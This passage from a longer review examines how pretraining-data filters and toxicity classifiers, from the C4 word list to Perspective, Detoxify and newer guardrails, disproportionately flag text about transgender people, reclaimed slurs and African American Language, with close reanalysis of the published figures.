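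After filtering, only 0.07 percent of C4's pages counted as AAL, or about 256,000 out of 365 million. If the list had deleted 42 percent of AAL pages, there would have been about 440,000 before, or 0.11 percent of the corpus. Removing the list would have raised the number of AAL pages by about 70 percent and still left them rare. Most of the scarcity has other causes, which could include the earlier filters, the kinds of site that Common Crawl collects, and a model that fails to recognise AAL outside Twitter.

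The list even affected how T5 processes text. A language model takes in text as units from a fixed vocabulary, and Google's researchers derived T5's English vocabulary from the filtered corpus. Because "sex" had disappeared from that corpus, it has no unit of its own, and the program that prepares text for T5 splits it into "s" and "ex".

Dodge and colleagues recommend against using word lists to filter web text at all. But lists have some advantages. They take little enough computation to run on hundreds of millions of pages, and anyone who has the list can check why a page was removed, which is impossible with a secret classifier. A developer can also delete an entry that does more harm than good.

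Editing the list helps only up to a point. Removing "sex" from it would restore the clinics' pages but also some of the pornography, because both use the word. A longer list would still miss abuse that uses no listed word. It would keep a politely worded case against a minority's rights and remove an angry reply that quotes a slur. The Washington Post's examination of C4, as Knowing Machines describes it, found text from white supremacist sites and from sites associated with anti-trans views.

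### The list against newer filters

Five years after that study, Stranisci and colleagues tested the C4 list, three other filters and three guardrails, which are programs that screen a finished model's inputs and outputs. They collected 102,727 English documents from a 2024 Common Crawl snapshot and looked for sentences that mention people of a particular gender or region of origin. Some sentences contained a term such as "transgender" or a nationality. Others named a person whose gender and country of birth the researchers could look up in Wikidata, a public database, so naming a female politician was enough for a sentence to count as a mention of women.

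Of the other filters, Hatebase is a list of slurs, mostly racist and misogynist ones. Dolma's classifier learned from Jigsaw's data, and HateBERT is a language model that its makers trained further on posts from Reddit communities banned for abuse. The guardrails were Meta's Llama Guard, MD-Judge, which comes from academic research, and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. The table gives the percentage of sentences that each system flagged:

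| Sentences mentioning | C4 list | Hatebase | Dolma | HateBERT | Llama Guard | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5 | 5.7 | 23.0 | 0.1 | 21.5 | 33.0 | 43.6 |
| Transgender people | 76.8 | 3.5 | 20.5 | 0.1 | 38.1 | 48.1 | 68.3 |
| Men | 47.3 | 6.0 | 23.5 | 0.1 | 19.4 | 31.3 | 42.1 |
| Women | 61.4 | 6.0 | 25.5 | 0.2 | 30.1 | 43.3 | 56.5 |
| Central Americans | 99.3 | 0.2 | 8.1 | 0.4 | 95.9 | 65.9 | 98.7 |
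| Western Europeans | 46.4 | 15.1 | 29.0 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 26.9 | 37.9 |

The C4 list flagged 76.8 percent of mentions of transgender people, compared with 48.5 percent of mentions of cisgender people (those who are not transgender). It also flagged 61.4 percent of mentions of women, compared with 47.3 percent of mentions of men. Hatebase flagged transgender mentions less often than cisgender ones, which the researchers attribute to the absence of trans-related vocabulary from its slurs. The lower rate doesn't indicate better treatment, since a list without anti-trans slurs cannot catch them.

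The paper concludes that all the filters and guardrails over-flag marginalised groups. Its appendix supports this for the C4 list and mostly for the guardrails, but hardly for the two learned filters. Dolma's classifier flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones, and women only slightly more often than men. Its flagging rate was much higher for people questioning their gender (50.9 percent) and Southern Asians (45.2 percent). HateBERT flagged almost nothing in any group.

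### What the percentages are percentages of

According to the paper, the rates in the table refer to 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so they don't show that the C4 list would remove three quarters of the web's sentences about transgender people. Each filter's rate also depends partly on what the other filters flag.

The C4 list can account for different shares of the flagged sentences about two groups even if it flags both equally often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the list flags 10 sentences about each of two equally large groups, and the other filters flag 10 more about the first group but only 3 more about the second. The list then accounts for 10 of 20 flagged sentences about the first group (50 percent) and 10 of 13 about the second (77 percent). These percentages are close to the real figures for cisgender and transgender mentions,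 respectively.

The published figures do not quite fit the paper's description either. If every sentence had triggered at least one filter, the four filters' rates for any group would add up to at least 100 percent. For cisgender mentions they add up to 77.3 percent, so the calculation must have included some sentences that no filter flagged. It is unclear how many there were or whether they were spread evenly across the groups.

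The transgender gap may still be real. The older copy of the C4 list contains two slurs for transgender people, and the guardrails, whose outputs were not used to select the sentences, show a gap in the same direction. But the gap's size and cause are uncertain. Pornographic sites use trans-related words as categories, as they do with "lesbian", and Stranisci and colleagues do not report how many of the flagged sentences were pornographic.

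The Central American result needs even more caution. The C4 list flags a sentence only if it contains a listed word, so practically all the Central American sentences must have contained one. The older copy of the list has no entry for any country or nationality in the region, so the mentions themselves are unlikely to have triggered the flags. Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard, which do not use the list, also flagged more than 95 percent of these sentences, while Dolma's classifier flagged 8.1 percent.

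One possible explanation is that many of the sentences came from a few sites with nearly identical sexual advertisements. In that case the confidence intervals, which are calculated as if each sentence were independent evidence, would be far too narrow. Stranisci and colleagues interpret the figure as a possible source of geographical bias in language models, but until someone examines the sentences, it could equally be a peculiarity of the sample.

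The guardrails MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed with the C4 word list from 2012 at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.50, and Llama Guard agreed with it at 0.25. All three agreed only weakly with the other filters. This suggests that sexual content, more than hatred, drives the overlap between the list and the guardrails. It does not prove that the guardrails react to single words, because sentences with sexual vocabulary often do have sexual content.

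The filters also missed some unsafe text. Of 257,210 sentences from the same documents that no filter had flagged, each guardrail classed between 3,921 and 10,800 as unsafe. Many of these classifications concerned privacy or copyright, which the filters were not built to detect. But MD-Judge classed 2,948 of the sentences as toxic or as misrepresenting a group, which the filters were meant to catch. Some of those 2,948 will be false positives.

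### What two readers would have kept

In the annotation study, the two linguistics students answered the question "Would you remove this document?" for each of the 500 sentences, rather than rating its toxicity. They could then describe the harm of keeping the document and the harm of removing it. This question suits a filter like C4's, which removes a whole document because of one sentence. It also sets a higher bar than a toxicity rating, since a reader can find a sentence offensive and still not want the page removed.

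The two annotators would have kept 91.3 percent of what the guardrails flagged and 88.5 percent of what the filters flagged. The sample favoured cases where the systems disagreed, so one of them must be wrong. It therefore contained little of the plain abuse that every system catches. The annotators also came from one university department, and two such people cannot represent the range of views on what a model should learn from. The researchers call the exercise a first-pass audit.

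The students' most common reason for keeping a sentence, given for 76 sentences, was that it contained practical information, often about health. Other reasons were political viewpoints and first-person testimony. Their comments on sex work show that the decision to keep a sentence can depend on the reader. One student wanted to keep an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad because some sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented, while an advertisement for webcam performers was marked for removal because it objectified sex workers. No filter had flagged either sentence, but all three guardrails had flagged both.

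A developer could reasonably remove both advertisements. A stricter reader would have kept fewer of the filter-flagged sentences than the students did, but one who removed three times as many would still have kept about 65 percent.

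## Why classifiers flag identity terms and reclaimed slurs

A trained classifier can learn to treat a group's name as a sign of abuse even if nobody put that name on a blocklist. It learns from labelled comments, and if a name appears there mostly in insults, the name raises the toxicity score of every text that contains it. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Jigsaw researchers Dixon, Li and colleagues traced the high scores that their early classifiers gave to "I am a gay man" to the training comments, where "gay" was far more common in toxic comments than in others.

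### How a name gains weight

Suppose that 10 percent of all training comments are toxic, but 50 percent of those that contain a certain identity term. The odds of toxicity are then 1 to 9 for comments in general and 1 to 1 for comments with the term, so the term multiplies the odds by nine. In the simplest kind of classifier, every word w contributes such a factor independently of the others:

odds(toxic) = (1/9) × r(w₁) × r(w₂) × …, where r(w) = P(w | toxic) / P(w | not toxic).

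A neutral word has r = 1, so a sentence of only neutral words scores 10 percent. Adding the identity term raises the score to 50 percent.

The identity term has an even larger effect in combination with other words. If a swear word multiplies the odds by five, a harmless complaint that contains it scores about 36 percent without the identity term and 83 percent with it. A filter with a threshold of 80 percent deletes only the second complaint. Such a filter is especially likely to delete writing by people about hostility towards their own group, because they have to name the group and often feel strongly about the subject.

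The real figures were close to this example. Dixon and colleagues worked with 127,820 comments from Wikipedia talk pages and reported how common various terms were in toxic comments and in all comments. In their test set, 9.6 percent of comments were toxic. If the same was true of the training comments, Bayes' rule gives the share of comments with each term that were toxic:

| Term | Share of toxic comments with the term | Share of all comments with the term | Implied share of comments with the term that were toxic |
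|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| lesbian | 0.1% | 0.04% | 24% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| transgender | 0.04% | 0.02% | 19% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| feminist | 0.05% | 0.05% | 10% |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 3% |

The last column is approximate because the published frequencies are rounded, but it shows that the imbalance affected some terms much more than others. "Feminist" was no more common in toxic comments than elsewhere, and "bisexual" was less common in them. "Transgender", one of the very rare terms, appeared in only about 26 of the 127,820 comments, so a handful of insults was enough to skew what the classifier learned about it.

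Jigsaw's classifiers were neural networks, which can in principle learn that a word means one thing after "I am a" and another in an insult. But a network learns this distinction only if ignoring it causes errors in training. Dixon and colleagues explain that the training data had so few harmless uses of the word that the network received no error signal to make it use context.

If all we know about a Wikipedia comment is that it contains "gay", 58 percent is a good estimate. It is a poor estimate for other kinds of web text, such as wedding announcements, memoirs and court reports, where the word is seldom an insult, but a classifier trained on talk pages still applies the same estimate.

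### Jigsaw's repair and how far it held

To measure the bias, Dixon and colleagues wrote template sentences with a gap for an identity term. Some were harmless ("I am a … person, ask me anything") and some were toxic ("I hate all …"). Filling the gaps with terms from a list of 51 produced 77,000 examples, half of them toxic. Only the term changes within a template, so any difference in scores between its versions must come from the term.

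Their main measure compares false positive rates. FPR is the share of all the harmless examples that the classifier flags, and FPRₜ is the same share for examples with the term t. The measure adds up the differences:

Σₜ |FPR − FPRₜ|.

It is zero if the classifier makes this kind of mistake equally often for every term.

Dixon and colleagues also needed a measure that does not depend on a threshold. The usual one is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUC can hide bias if researchers calculate it separately for each group. In an invented example, Dixon and colleagues gave comments containing "short" higher scores, whether toxic or harmless, than comments containing "tall" or "average". The AUC within each group was 0.93, because toxic comments still tended to outscore harmless ones. But many harmless "short" comments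 outscored toxic comments from the other groups, so a single threshold low enough to remove those toxic comments would also remove the harmless "short" ones. The researchers therefore mixed each group's comments with an equal number from the whole collection and calculated the AUC of each mixture, which was 0.79 for "short" and 0.84 for the other two.

To repair the dataset, the researchers added harmless Wikipedia passages containing the worst-affected terms until the share of toxic examples with each term matched the share in the whole dataset. They did this separately for comments of different lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short and the network was sensitive to length. They added 4,620 passages in total. By the rounded figures above, "gay" alone would have needed about 3,200. They did not have to label every passage, because encyclopaedia articles are rarely abusive, and in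 a check of 1,000 passages, 99.5 percent were harmless.

The summed differences in false positive rates fell 29 percent, from 74.13 to 52.94. Each difference can be at most 1, so a sum over 51 terms can't exceed 51, and the published figures probably add together all ten training runs of each classifier. If that's right, the average term's rate was about 15 percentage points from the overall rate before the repair and about 10 points from it afterward. Adding 4,620 random passages instead raised the sum slightly, to 77.72, so the improvement came from the choice of passages. The repair barely changed general performance, lowering the AUC on ordinary comments from 0.960 to 0.959.

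About 70 percent of the measured bias therefore remained, and Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that performance was still not uniform. The method also helps only with terms that someone has thought to include. It teaches the classifier that "gay" is harmless in encyclopaedic prose, but this may do little to keep it from flagging a joke or an angry post by a gay writer. Tests on template sentences cannot show whether it does, because those sentences are much simpler than real comments. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan 2019) later introduced finer measures of bias, along with a Jigsaw test set of real comments in which crowd workers had marked references to identity.

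There is some evidence that the problem has shrunk for at least some terms. In the 2026 audit, Dolma's classifier did not flag transgender mentions more often than cisgender ones, even though it was also trained on Jigsaw's data.

Dixon and colleagues point out that the harm a biased score does depends on how it is used. If moderators read the highest-scoring comments first and publish the acceptable ones, comments with "gay" may appear sooner than others. But a filter that deletes everything above a threshold removes discussion of subjects that people need the word to talk about.

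### The same word from different speakers

Slurs are a harder problem than identity terms such as "gay" because they often are abusive, and adding encyclopaedia passages to the classifier's training data won't give it examples of the exceptions. There are two main kinds of exception.

The first is reclamation. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) follow the philosopher Robin Jeshion in distinguishing two forms: insular reclamation, in which the word expresses camaraderie among insiders, and pride reclamation, in which it expresses dignity in belonging to the group, as in the "Dyke Marches" that lesbians hold in several cities. Both depend on who is speaking. A slur assigns someone to a group and expresses a view of that group, usually disgust or hatred. When the speaker belongs to the group, listeners have good reason to assume a different view.

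The second exception is mentioning a slur rather than using it. Speakers use a slur when they apply it to a person, and mention it when they talk about the word or report what someone else said. For example, "A man called me a dyke today" mentions the slur to report an insult. Who is speaking matters less for mention, so outsiders can often acceptably mention a slur that they could not acceptably use. People who quote abuse to condemn it rely on the same distinction.

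Insults without slurs can be affectionate too. *The use of 'reading' as an interactional practice of mock impoliteness* (McKinnon, 2017) studied how drag queens "read" one another, or trade cutting remarks, backstage. An outsider could take these remarks for real rudeness, but insiders value them as practice in "building a thick skin" against a hostile world. A toxicity label based on rudeness is likely to be wrong for such talk, because mock rudeness uses the same words as real rudeness.

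### What gender-queer annotators judged harmful

Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, measured how much the speaker matters. They took 3 million tweets by about 3,000 people who gave non-binary pronouns in their Twitter profiles, and picked tweets that contained a slur and seemed harmless but had received a high toxicity score from Detoxify. They replaced the slurs with gaps to make 109 templates, then filled these with eight LGBTQ slurs, from "queer", which is now widely accepted, to words that remain highly offensive. They called the resulting dataset QueerReclaimLex.

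Six transgender and non-binary annotators, recruited through the organisation Queer in AI, rated the texts, with two annotators per text. Each annotator rated a text twice, once assuming the author belonged to the group the slur targets and once assuming the author did not. They judged 15.5 percent of the texts harmful when they assumed the author was a member of the group and 82.4 percent when they assumed the author was not.

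Part of this gap came from the instructions, which listed nine ways an outsider's post could be harmful, including using a slur pejoratively and stereotyping a minority. Only two criteria, putting somebody in fear of injury and defending an oppressive system, applied to everyone. An annotator who followed the instructions strictly could not have marked an insider's post as harmful just because it used a slur as an insult. The annotators seem to have been less strict, since they were more likely to mark insiders' posts as harmful when the slur labelled somebody else. They never marked a post as harmful when an insider was recalling being called a slur. Among outsiders' posts, they were more lenient towards quotations, recollections, counterspeech and discussions of the word, as the distinction between use and mention would suggest.

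Dorn and colleagues then tested Perspective, Detoxify and three language models. The most quoted results are for 464 texts that both annotators thought clearly came from an insider, for example because the author calls the group "us". On these texts, Perspective's precision was 0.08 and Detoxify's was 0.04, so more than nine in ten of the texts each one flagged were harmless.

The published recall values for these texts are all multiples of one fifteenth. Combined with the precision values, this implies that only 15 of the 464 texts counted as harmful, so a system that flagged all 464 would have had a precision of 0.03. The same values imply that Perspective flagged roughly 90 texts and passed about four in five of the harmless ones, while Detoxify flagged between 200 and 260, including about half of the harmless ones.

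The researchers tested only tweets that Detoxify had already scored as highly toxic, which also inflates the error. Detoxify was bound to do badly on these tweets, and Perspective's error may be inflated too, because the two systems were trained on related data. The test shows that these mistakes occur and what they look like, but not how common they are among all the harmless tweets in which insiders use slurs.

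The language models received a definition of harm and, in some versions of the test, a statement that an insider had written the post. In the final version they also saw four worked examples that explained the reasoning. The table gives precision for the 464 texts, with recall in brackets:

| Model | Post alone | Told that an insider wrote it | Told, with worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.05 (0.93) | 0.07 (0.80) | 0.10 (0.73) |
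| LLaMA 2 | 0.06 (0.87) | 0.06 (0.87) | 0.14 (0.73) |
| Mistral | 0.08 (0.73) | 0.11 (0.40) | 0.19 (0.33) |

Information about the author helped only to a limited extent. The models still flagged many posts by insiders, even though the definition in the prompt largely exempted them.

Another calculation by Dorn and colleagues suggests why. The choice of slur alone explained at most 5 percent of the variation in the annotators' harm scores, but at least 19 percent of the variation in each language model's scores when the model saw only the post. The models relied much more on the particular word than the annotators did, though less so as the prompts gave more context. Dixon and colleagues had found the same reliance with "gay".

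### Drag queens and white nationalists

Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens*, tested Perspective on real tweets by prominent American drag queens instead of on templates. A significant number of the drag queens' accounts scored higher for toxicity than white nationalists' accounts. When the researchers read the tweets, they found conventionally offensive words that had a different meaning in LGBTQ speech.

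The white nationalists' scores reflect the wording of these particular accounts, not a judgement that white nationalism is harmless. A white nationalist who wants to win over the public has good reason to write politely, and Perspective is weak at detecting prejudice expressed this way. Hartmann and colleagues cite one study in which it detected antisemitism only at a very basic level, and another in which it systematically missed hate speech that readers need background knowledge to recognise. The scores of both the drag queens and the white nationalists are what one would expect from a measure of politeness. A corpus filter based on such scores would remove more of the drag queens' writing than of the white nationalists'.

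### Do newer systems do better?

GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2 are old, and newer language models are generally much better at using context. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four moderation systems (from OpenAI, Meta, Google and the Allen Institute for AI) and four general-purpose language models, including GPT-4o, with Perspective for comparison. They used the 300 posts that Chance and colleagues had collected for their earlier study, 100 for each of three slurs, which the researchers call the n-word, the f-word and the b-word.

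None of the systems reliably agreed with the community annotators, and all did worst on language that Black communities have reclaimed. Systems built for moderation performed about as well as the others. The researchers also added explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. This affected only systems that take their policy from the prompt, and it changed their stated reasons more than their decisions.

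Some of this disagreement may come from how the researchers tested the models. Llama Guard, for example, does not classify slurs as reclaimed or derogatory, so the researchers counted every post it flagged as unsafe as a derogatory classification. A post flagged for sexual content would therefore count as a misclassification of the slur. The study is from 2026, but its general-purpose models date from 2024, so it does not show how well the best current models would do.

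The larger difficulty is that the annotators disagreed among themselves. Chance and colleagues recruited 21 people from the affected communities, gave them no training, and asked them about each post's context and whether they would report it as hate speech. Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 means chance agreement, was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.06 for the n-word. A system's labels cannot reliably match those of a group whose members barely agree with each other. This may help explain why the systems did worst on the n-word, where agreement was lowest.

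The annotators of QueerReclaimLex had agreed much more, on 83 percent of the texts when they assumed an insider had written them. Their detailed definition of harm specified in advance how much the speaker's identity should count, whereas Chance and colleagues let each person decide. The interviews in that study suggest that people's answers depended on their own history with the word. The words also have different histories. Companies put the b-word on lip balm and restaurant signs, but an outsider can still lose a job for using the n-word. A single rule for reclaimed slurs would therefore misrepresent many of the people it is supposed to serve.

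The new data partly confirm the older criticism. Chance and colleagues asked annotators whether they would report each post if a member of the targeted group had written it, and whether they would if an outsider had. For the n-word and the f-word, Perspective's scores were closer to the answers about outsiders, so the tool in effect scores posts containing these words as if outsiders had written them.

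### The case for assuming an outsider

For anonymous web text, that assumption may be the right one. A filter usually cannot know who wrote a page, and outsiders who use slurs are often abusive. Suppose that a share q of the texts containing a slur comes from insiders, and take the harm rates from QueerReclaimLex at face value. The share of harmful texts is then

0.155q + 0.824(1 − q),

which is more than half unless insiders wrote at least 48 percent of them. If insiders wrote 10 of every 100 texts, about 76 of the 100 would be harmful, and a filter that deleted them all would be right three times out of four. It would also delete everything the insiders wrote, including the eight or so harmless texts among their ten.

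We don't know the real value of q. *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride* (2026) reports that reclaimed uses were far rarer than others in the data for MultiPRIDE, a 2026 competition to detect reclaimed LGBTQ slurs in English, Spanish and Italian tweets. The rarity of reclaimed uses favours the strict filter, but a tweet that isn't a reclaimed use can still be harmless, for example because it quotes the slur.

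Existing filters also missed much of the abuse. If we assume that outsiders wrote the QueerReclaimLex texts, Detoxify caught 47 percent of the harmful ones and Perspective about 28 percent. Changing the threshold cannot solve this, because lowering it to catch more abuse by outsiders also removes more texts in which insiders use the same words.

One possible remedy is to give the classifier information about the writer. Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, combined a model trained on signals of the writer's identity with one trained to detect hate speech. In Italian and Spanish, the combined model's performance was statistically comparable to that of a standard classifier. Even if this approach worked better, a developer would have to guess the sexuality or ethnicity of millions of people without their consent, and abusers could learn to pose as insiders.

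Clues in the text about a writer's identity raise fewer privacy problems. A phrase such as "some of us" often shows that the writer belongs to the group, and annotators found such signs in 464 of the QueerReclaimLex texts. Every system had its lowest precision on these texts, partly because so few of them were harmful. But Detoxify still flagged about half of the harmless ones, so not knowing who the speaker is explains only some of the errors.

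Corpus developers have another reason to be strict that social media platforms do not. A language model belongs to no group that could reclaim a slur, so if it repeated insiders' banter to a user, the user might reasonably take it as an insult. But a model whose training data contains slurs only in abuse is unlikely to recognise a friendly one, and developers now use language models to moderate other people's speech. Chance and Chang had expected general-purpose models to handle reclaimed slurs better than moderation systems, because they suspected that training a model specifically for moderation makes it worse at judging context. The general-purpose models showed no clear advantage. But developers had built the moderation systems on general-purpose models too, so the comparison does not show how much a model gains from the speech that a stricter filter would remove.

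## Why minority dialects score as toxic

Writers can get a high toxicity score just by writing the way they talk, even if they don't name a group or insult anybody. Everyone speaks a dialect, which is a variety of a language with its own vocabulary, grammar and pronunciation, shared by the people of a region or community. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) uses the name White Mainstream English for the variety that American classrooms and news publications treat as standard. This variety also dominates the web text that developers collect. Dodge and colleagues applied a dialect model to C4, and it classified 97.8 percent of the pages as white-aligned English.

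AAL follows its own grammatical rules, so its differences from mainstream English are not mistakes. "He be driving" describes a habit, "He at home" needs no "is", and "None of my cars ain't rented" has two negatives where mainstream English allows one. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) adds that AAL often signals a cultural identity, so someone who can write both varieties may have a reason to choose AAL.

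None of these constructions is rude. AAL gets high scores because some words that are ordinary in the dialect are rude outside it, because annotators misread the dialect, and because the training data contains few harmless examples of it. These causes overlap, but each needs a different remedy.

### Ordinary words that outsiders find rude

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) contains the best-known evidence. In one of its examples, Perspective scored "I saw him yesterday" as 6 percent toxic and "I saw his ass yesterday" as 95 percent toxic, though the two sentences can mean the same thing in AAL. A friendly greeting with a respelled form of the N-word scored 90 percent, compared with 7 percent for "What's up, bro!"

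To find out where such scores come from, the researchers examined two collections of tweets that crowd workers had labelled, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000. They used the same dialect model as the C4 study to estimate how likely each tweet was to be in AAL. This probability correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection and at 0.35 with "abusive" in the larger one. Both correlations held up when the researchers left out the tweets containing any given word, so no single word explained them.

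AAL correlated with labels for incivility but hardly at all with the hate labels, which mark intolerance. In the smaller collection, its correlation with "hate speech" was slightly negative (−0.06). In the larger one, its correlation with "hateful" was 0.14, but this fell to 0.05 without the tweets that contained the respelled N-word. A developer who filtered only on hate labels might therefore remove much less AAL, provided the classifier did not flag text for that one word.

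These correlations don't prove that the labels are wrong, because the AAL tweets in the collections may have contained more insults. The smaller collection's creators found its tweets by starting from 1,000 terms in Hatebase, a list of slurs, so it isn't a representative sample of anyone's writing. Sap and colleagues assume that tweets are equally toxic on average across dialects, and concede that testing this would take a deep understanding of each community's norms about swearing.

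### What annotators did when they knew the dialect

If annotators misread AAL, telling them about the dialect should change their labels. Sap and colleagues tested this with 1,351 tweets and three separate groups of crowd workers. One group saw only the tweet. Another also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and the last saw the likely race of its author, which the researchers inferred from the dialect. The table shows how often workers answered "yes" for the AAL tweets:

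| What workers saw | "Could be offensive to anyone" | "Offensive to you" |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet alone | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Tweet and likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Tweet and author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

With "maybe" counted as half a yes, the average rating for offence to anyone fell from 0.55 to 0.44 in both informed groups. Workers' own offence fell significantly, from 0.33 to 0.25, only when they saw the author's likely race.

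However, the instructions for both informed groups also told workers that the respelled N-word and the suffix "-ass" are harmless in AAL or when Black people use them. Some workers may have simply followed this advice instead of applying what they knew about the dialect, and others may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. About three quarters of the workers were white, and the study doesn't establish which of their labels AAL speakers would have agreed with. The result is still useful in practice, because a few lines of instructions removed about a fifth of the measured offensiveness. Most of it remained, either because the tweets were offensive in any dialect or because a few lines were not enough.

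Misreadings sometimes reflect an annotator's prejudice. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) also cites a finding from *Annotators with Attitudes* that people who endorsed racist beliefs more strongly were more likely to rate AAL as toxic. Better instructions may do little to change these annotators' ratings.

### Too few harmless examples

A classifier trained on these labels has hardly any chance to learn what harmless AAL looks like. *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (2021) reports that annotators labelled 98 percent of the AAL tweets in the smaller collection as toxic, compared with 80 percent of those in standard English. That left only about 100 of the 4,878 AAL tweets labelled harmless. The classifier can get nearly all of its AAL examples right by treating the dialect itself as a sign of toxicity, much as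 Jigsaw's early classifiers treated the word "gay".

Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on each collection and compared its false positive rates and accuracy for the two varieties:

| Collection and label | AAL: false positives | White-aligned: false positives | AAL: accuracy | White-aligned: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Larger, "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% | 81.4% | 82.7% |

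The classifier trained on the smaller collection was more accurate on AAL than on white-aligned English, even though it wrongly labelled almost half of the "non-offensive" AAL tweets as offensive. There were so few of these tweets that the mistakes barely affected its accuracy. A developer who checked only accuracy for each dialect would have concluded that the classifier favoured AAL.

The well-known figure of 46.3 percent is uncertain for two reasons. First, the researchers calculated errors label by label, so the tweets without the label "offensive" appear to include those labelled "hate speech". About 4 percent of the AAL tweets in the collection were hate speech and only 2 percent were harmless, so some of the "false positives" may be hateful tweets that the classifier called offensive. Second, the figure is probably based on only a few dozen tweets, because the test portion was 15 percent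 of the collection and few of its AAL tweets lacked the "offensive" label. Both problems affect the larger collection less, because two thirds of its tweets were harmless or spam, and the gap between dialects there is still almost sixfold.

The researchers then ran both classifiers on tweets not selected for offensiveness. On average, the classifier trained on the smaller collection gave AAL tweets a 38.7 percent probability of being offensive, against 18.5 percent for white-aligned tweets. For tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey, the averages were 20.0 percent for African American users and 13.5 percent for white users. The survey comparison does not depend on the dialect model, which may treat rude words as signs of AAL. The gap is smaller partly because many African Americans don't use AAL in every tweet, or at all.

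Perspective's scores correlated with AAL at 0.31 and 0.45 in the two labelled collections, but at only 0.06 in a random sample of tweets. Their correlation with African American authorship was 0.04. The bias was statistically significant in every case, but studies that use collections rich in slurs will exaggerate how biased a filter would be on everyday writing.

Other researchers have found bias in the same direction. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of tweets, and all five tended to label AAL as abusive at substantially higher rates. Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, tested ready-made tools, including Perspective and Detoxify, on YouTube and Twitter text and on spoken interviews, and found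 that most were biased against AAL expressions.

### The check on Dolma's classifier

*Dolma* (2024) tests the corpus's own toxicity filter for dialect bias. It takes comments from Reddit forums devoted to particular countries, keeping forums with more than 50,000 comments, and calculates the percentage of each forum's comments that the classifier would mark as toxic at different thresholds. Varying the threshold is useful because two varieties of English can be flagged at similar rates at a strict setting and at very different rates at a lenient one.

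But the check compares countries, and AAL is a variety within one country. A forum about the United States mixes AAL with every other kind of American English, so its average score would barely change even if the classifier flagged most AAL comments. Differences between countries would also be hard to interpret, because forums differ in their subjects and in how strictly their moderators remove abuse. The check could reveal a large bias against a national variety such as Indian or Nigerian English, but it could not rule out bias against AAL.

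### How much AAL the corpora contain

Deas and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on training text itself. They searched 12 openly available corpora, taking samples of the four largest, and counted the documents for which the dialect model considered AAL the most probable variety:

| Corpus | Share of documents classed as AAL |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
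| The Pile | 0.08% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.01% |
| RedPajama (first version) | 0.007% |

RedPajama-v2, which had the highest share of African American Language (AAL), had gone through relatively little filtering. The usual range of 0.007 to 0.18 percent excludes FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational pages that the researchers treated as a baseline, where the share was 0.0009 percent. Across the corpora, 17 percent of the AAL documents appear in more than one corpus.

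The researchers contrast these shares with the roughly 10 percent of Americans who speak AAL, but the gap is a poor measure of what filters remove. AAL would be scarce in these corpora even without filtering, because people who speak it often write in mainstream English and much of the English-language web comes from outside the United States.

The dialect model is a further problem. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, calls recognising a dialect from writing "tricky and contended" and prefers dialect labels from people. Deas and colleagues had three native AAL speakers with training in linguistics check a sample from C4:

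| Model's probability of AAL | Documents in C4 | Share in which annotators found AAL features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| Above 0.9 | 120 | 23.0% |

The model's error rate rose with its confidence. Many of the documents it most confidently flagged as African American Language (AAL) were lists of search terms or of artists such as Lil Wayne, whose names resemble AAL spellings. When each row is weighted by its size, only about 42 percent of the flagged documents contained any AAL. The true share of AAL in the corpora could therefore be lower than the published figure, or higher if the model also misses a lot of AAL.

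### Sixteen filters compared

Low shares of AAL could come from the filters or the sources, so Deas and colleagues ran 16 filters on two sets of 235,490 web texts. The model had classed one set as AAL and the other as white-aligned, each text with a probability of at least 0.8. The filters included an English detector, Dolma's toxicity classifier, quality filters that compare a page with chosen reference texts, and language models that grade a page's educational value or general quality.

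Thirteen of the 16 filters, including the language detector and the toxicity filter, gave mainstream English the better average score. Two of the three exceptions were quality filters trained to favor pages resembling Wikipedia. This is surprising, since Wikipedia is written in formal mainstream English and other filters that used it as a reference did not favor AAL. The two filters may have favored AAL because many of the supposed AAL texts were track listings and artists' names, which are also common in Wikipedia's articles on albums.

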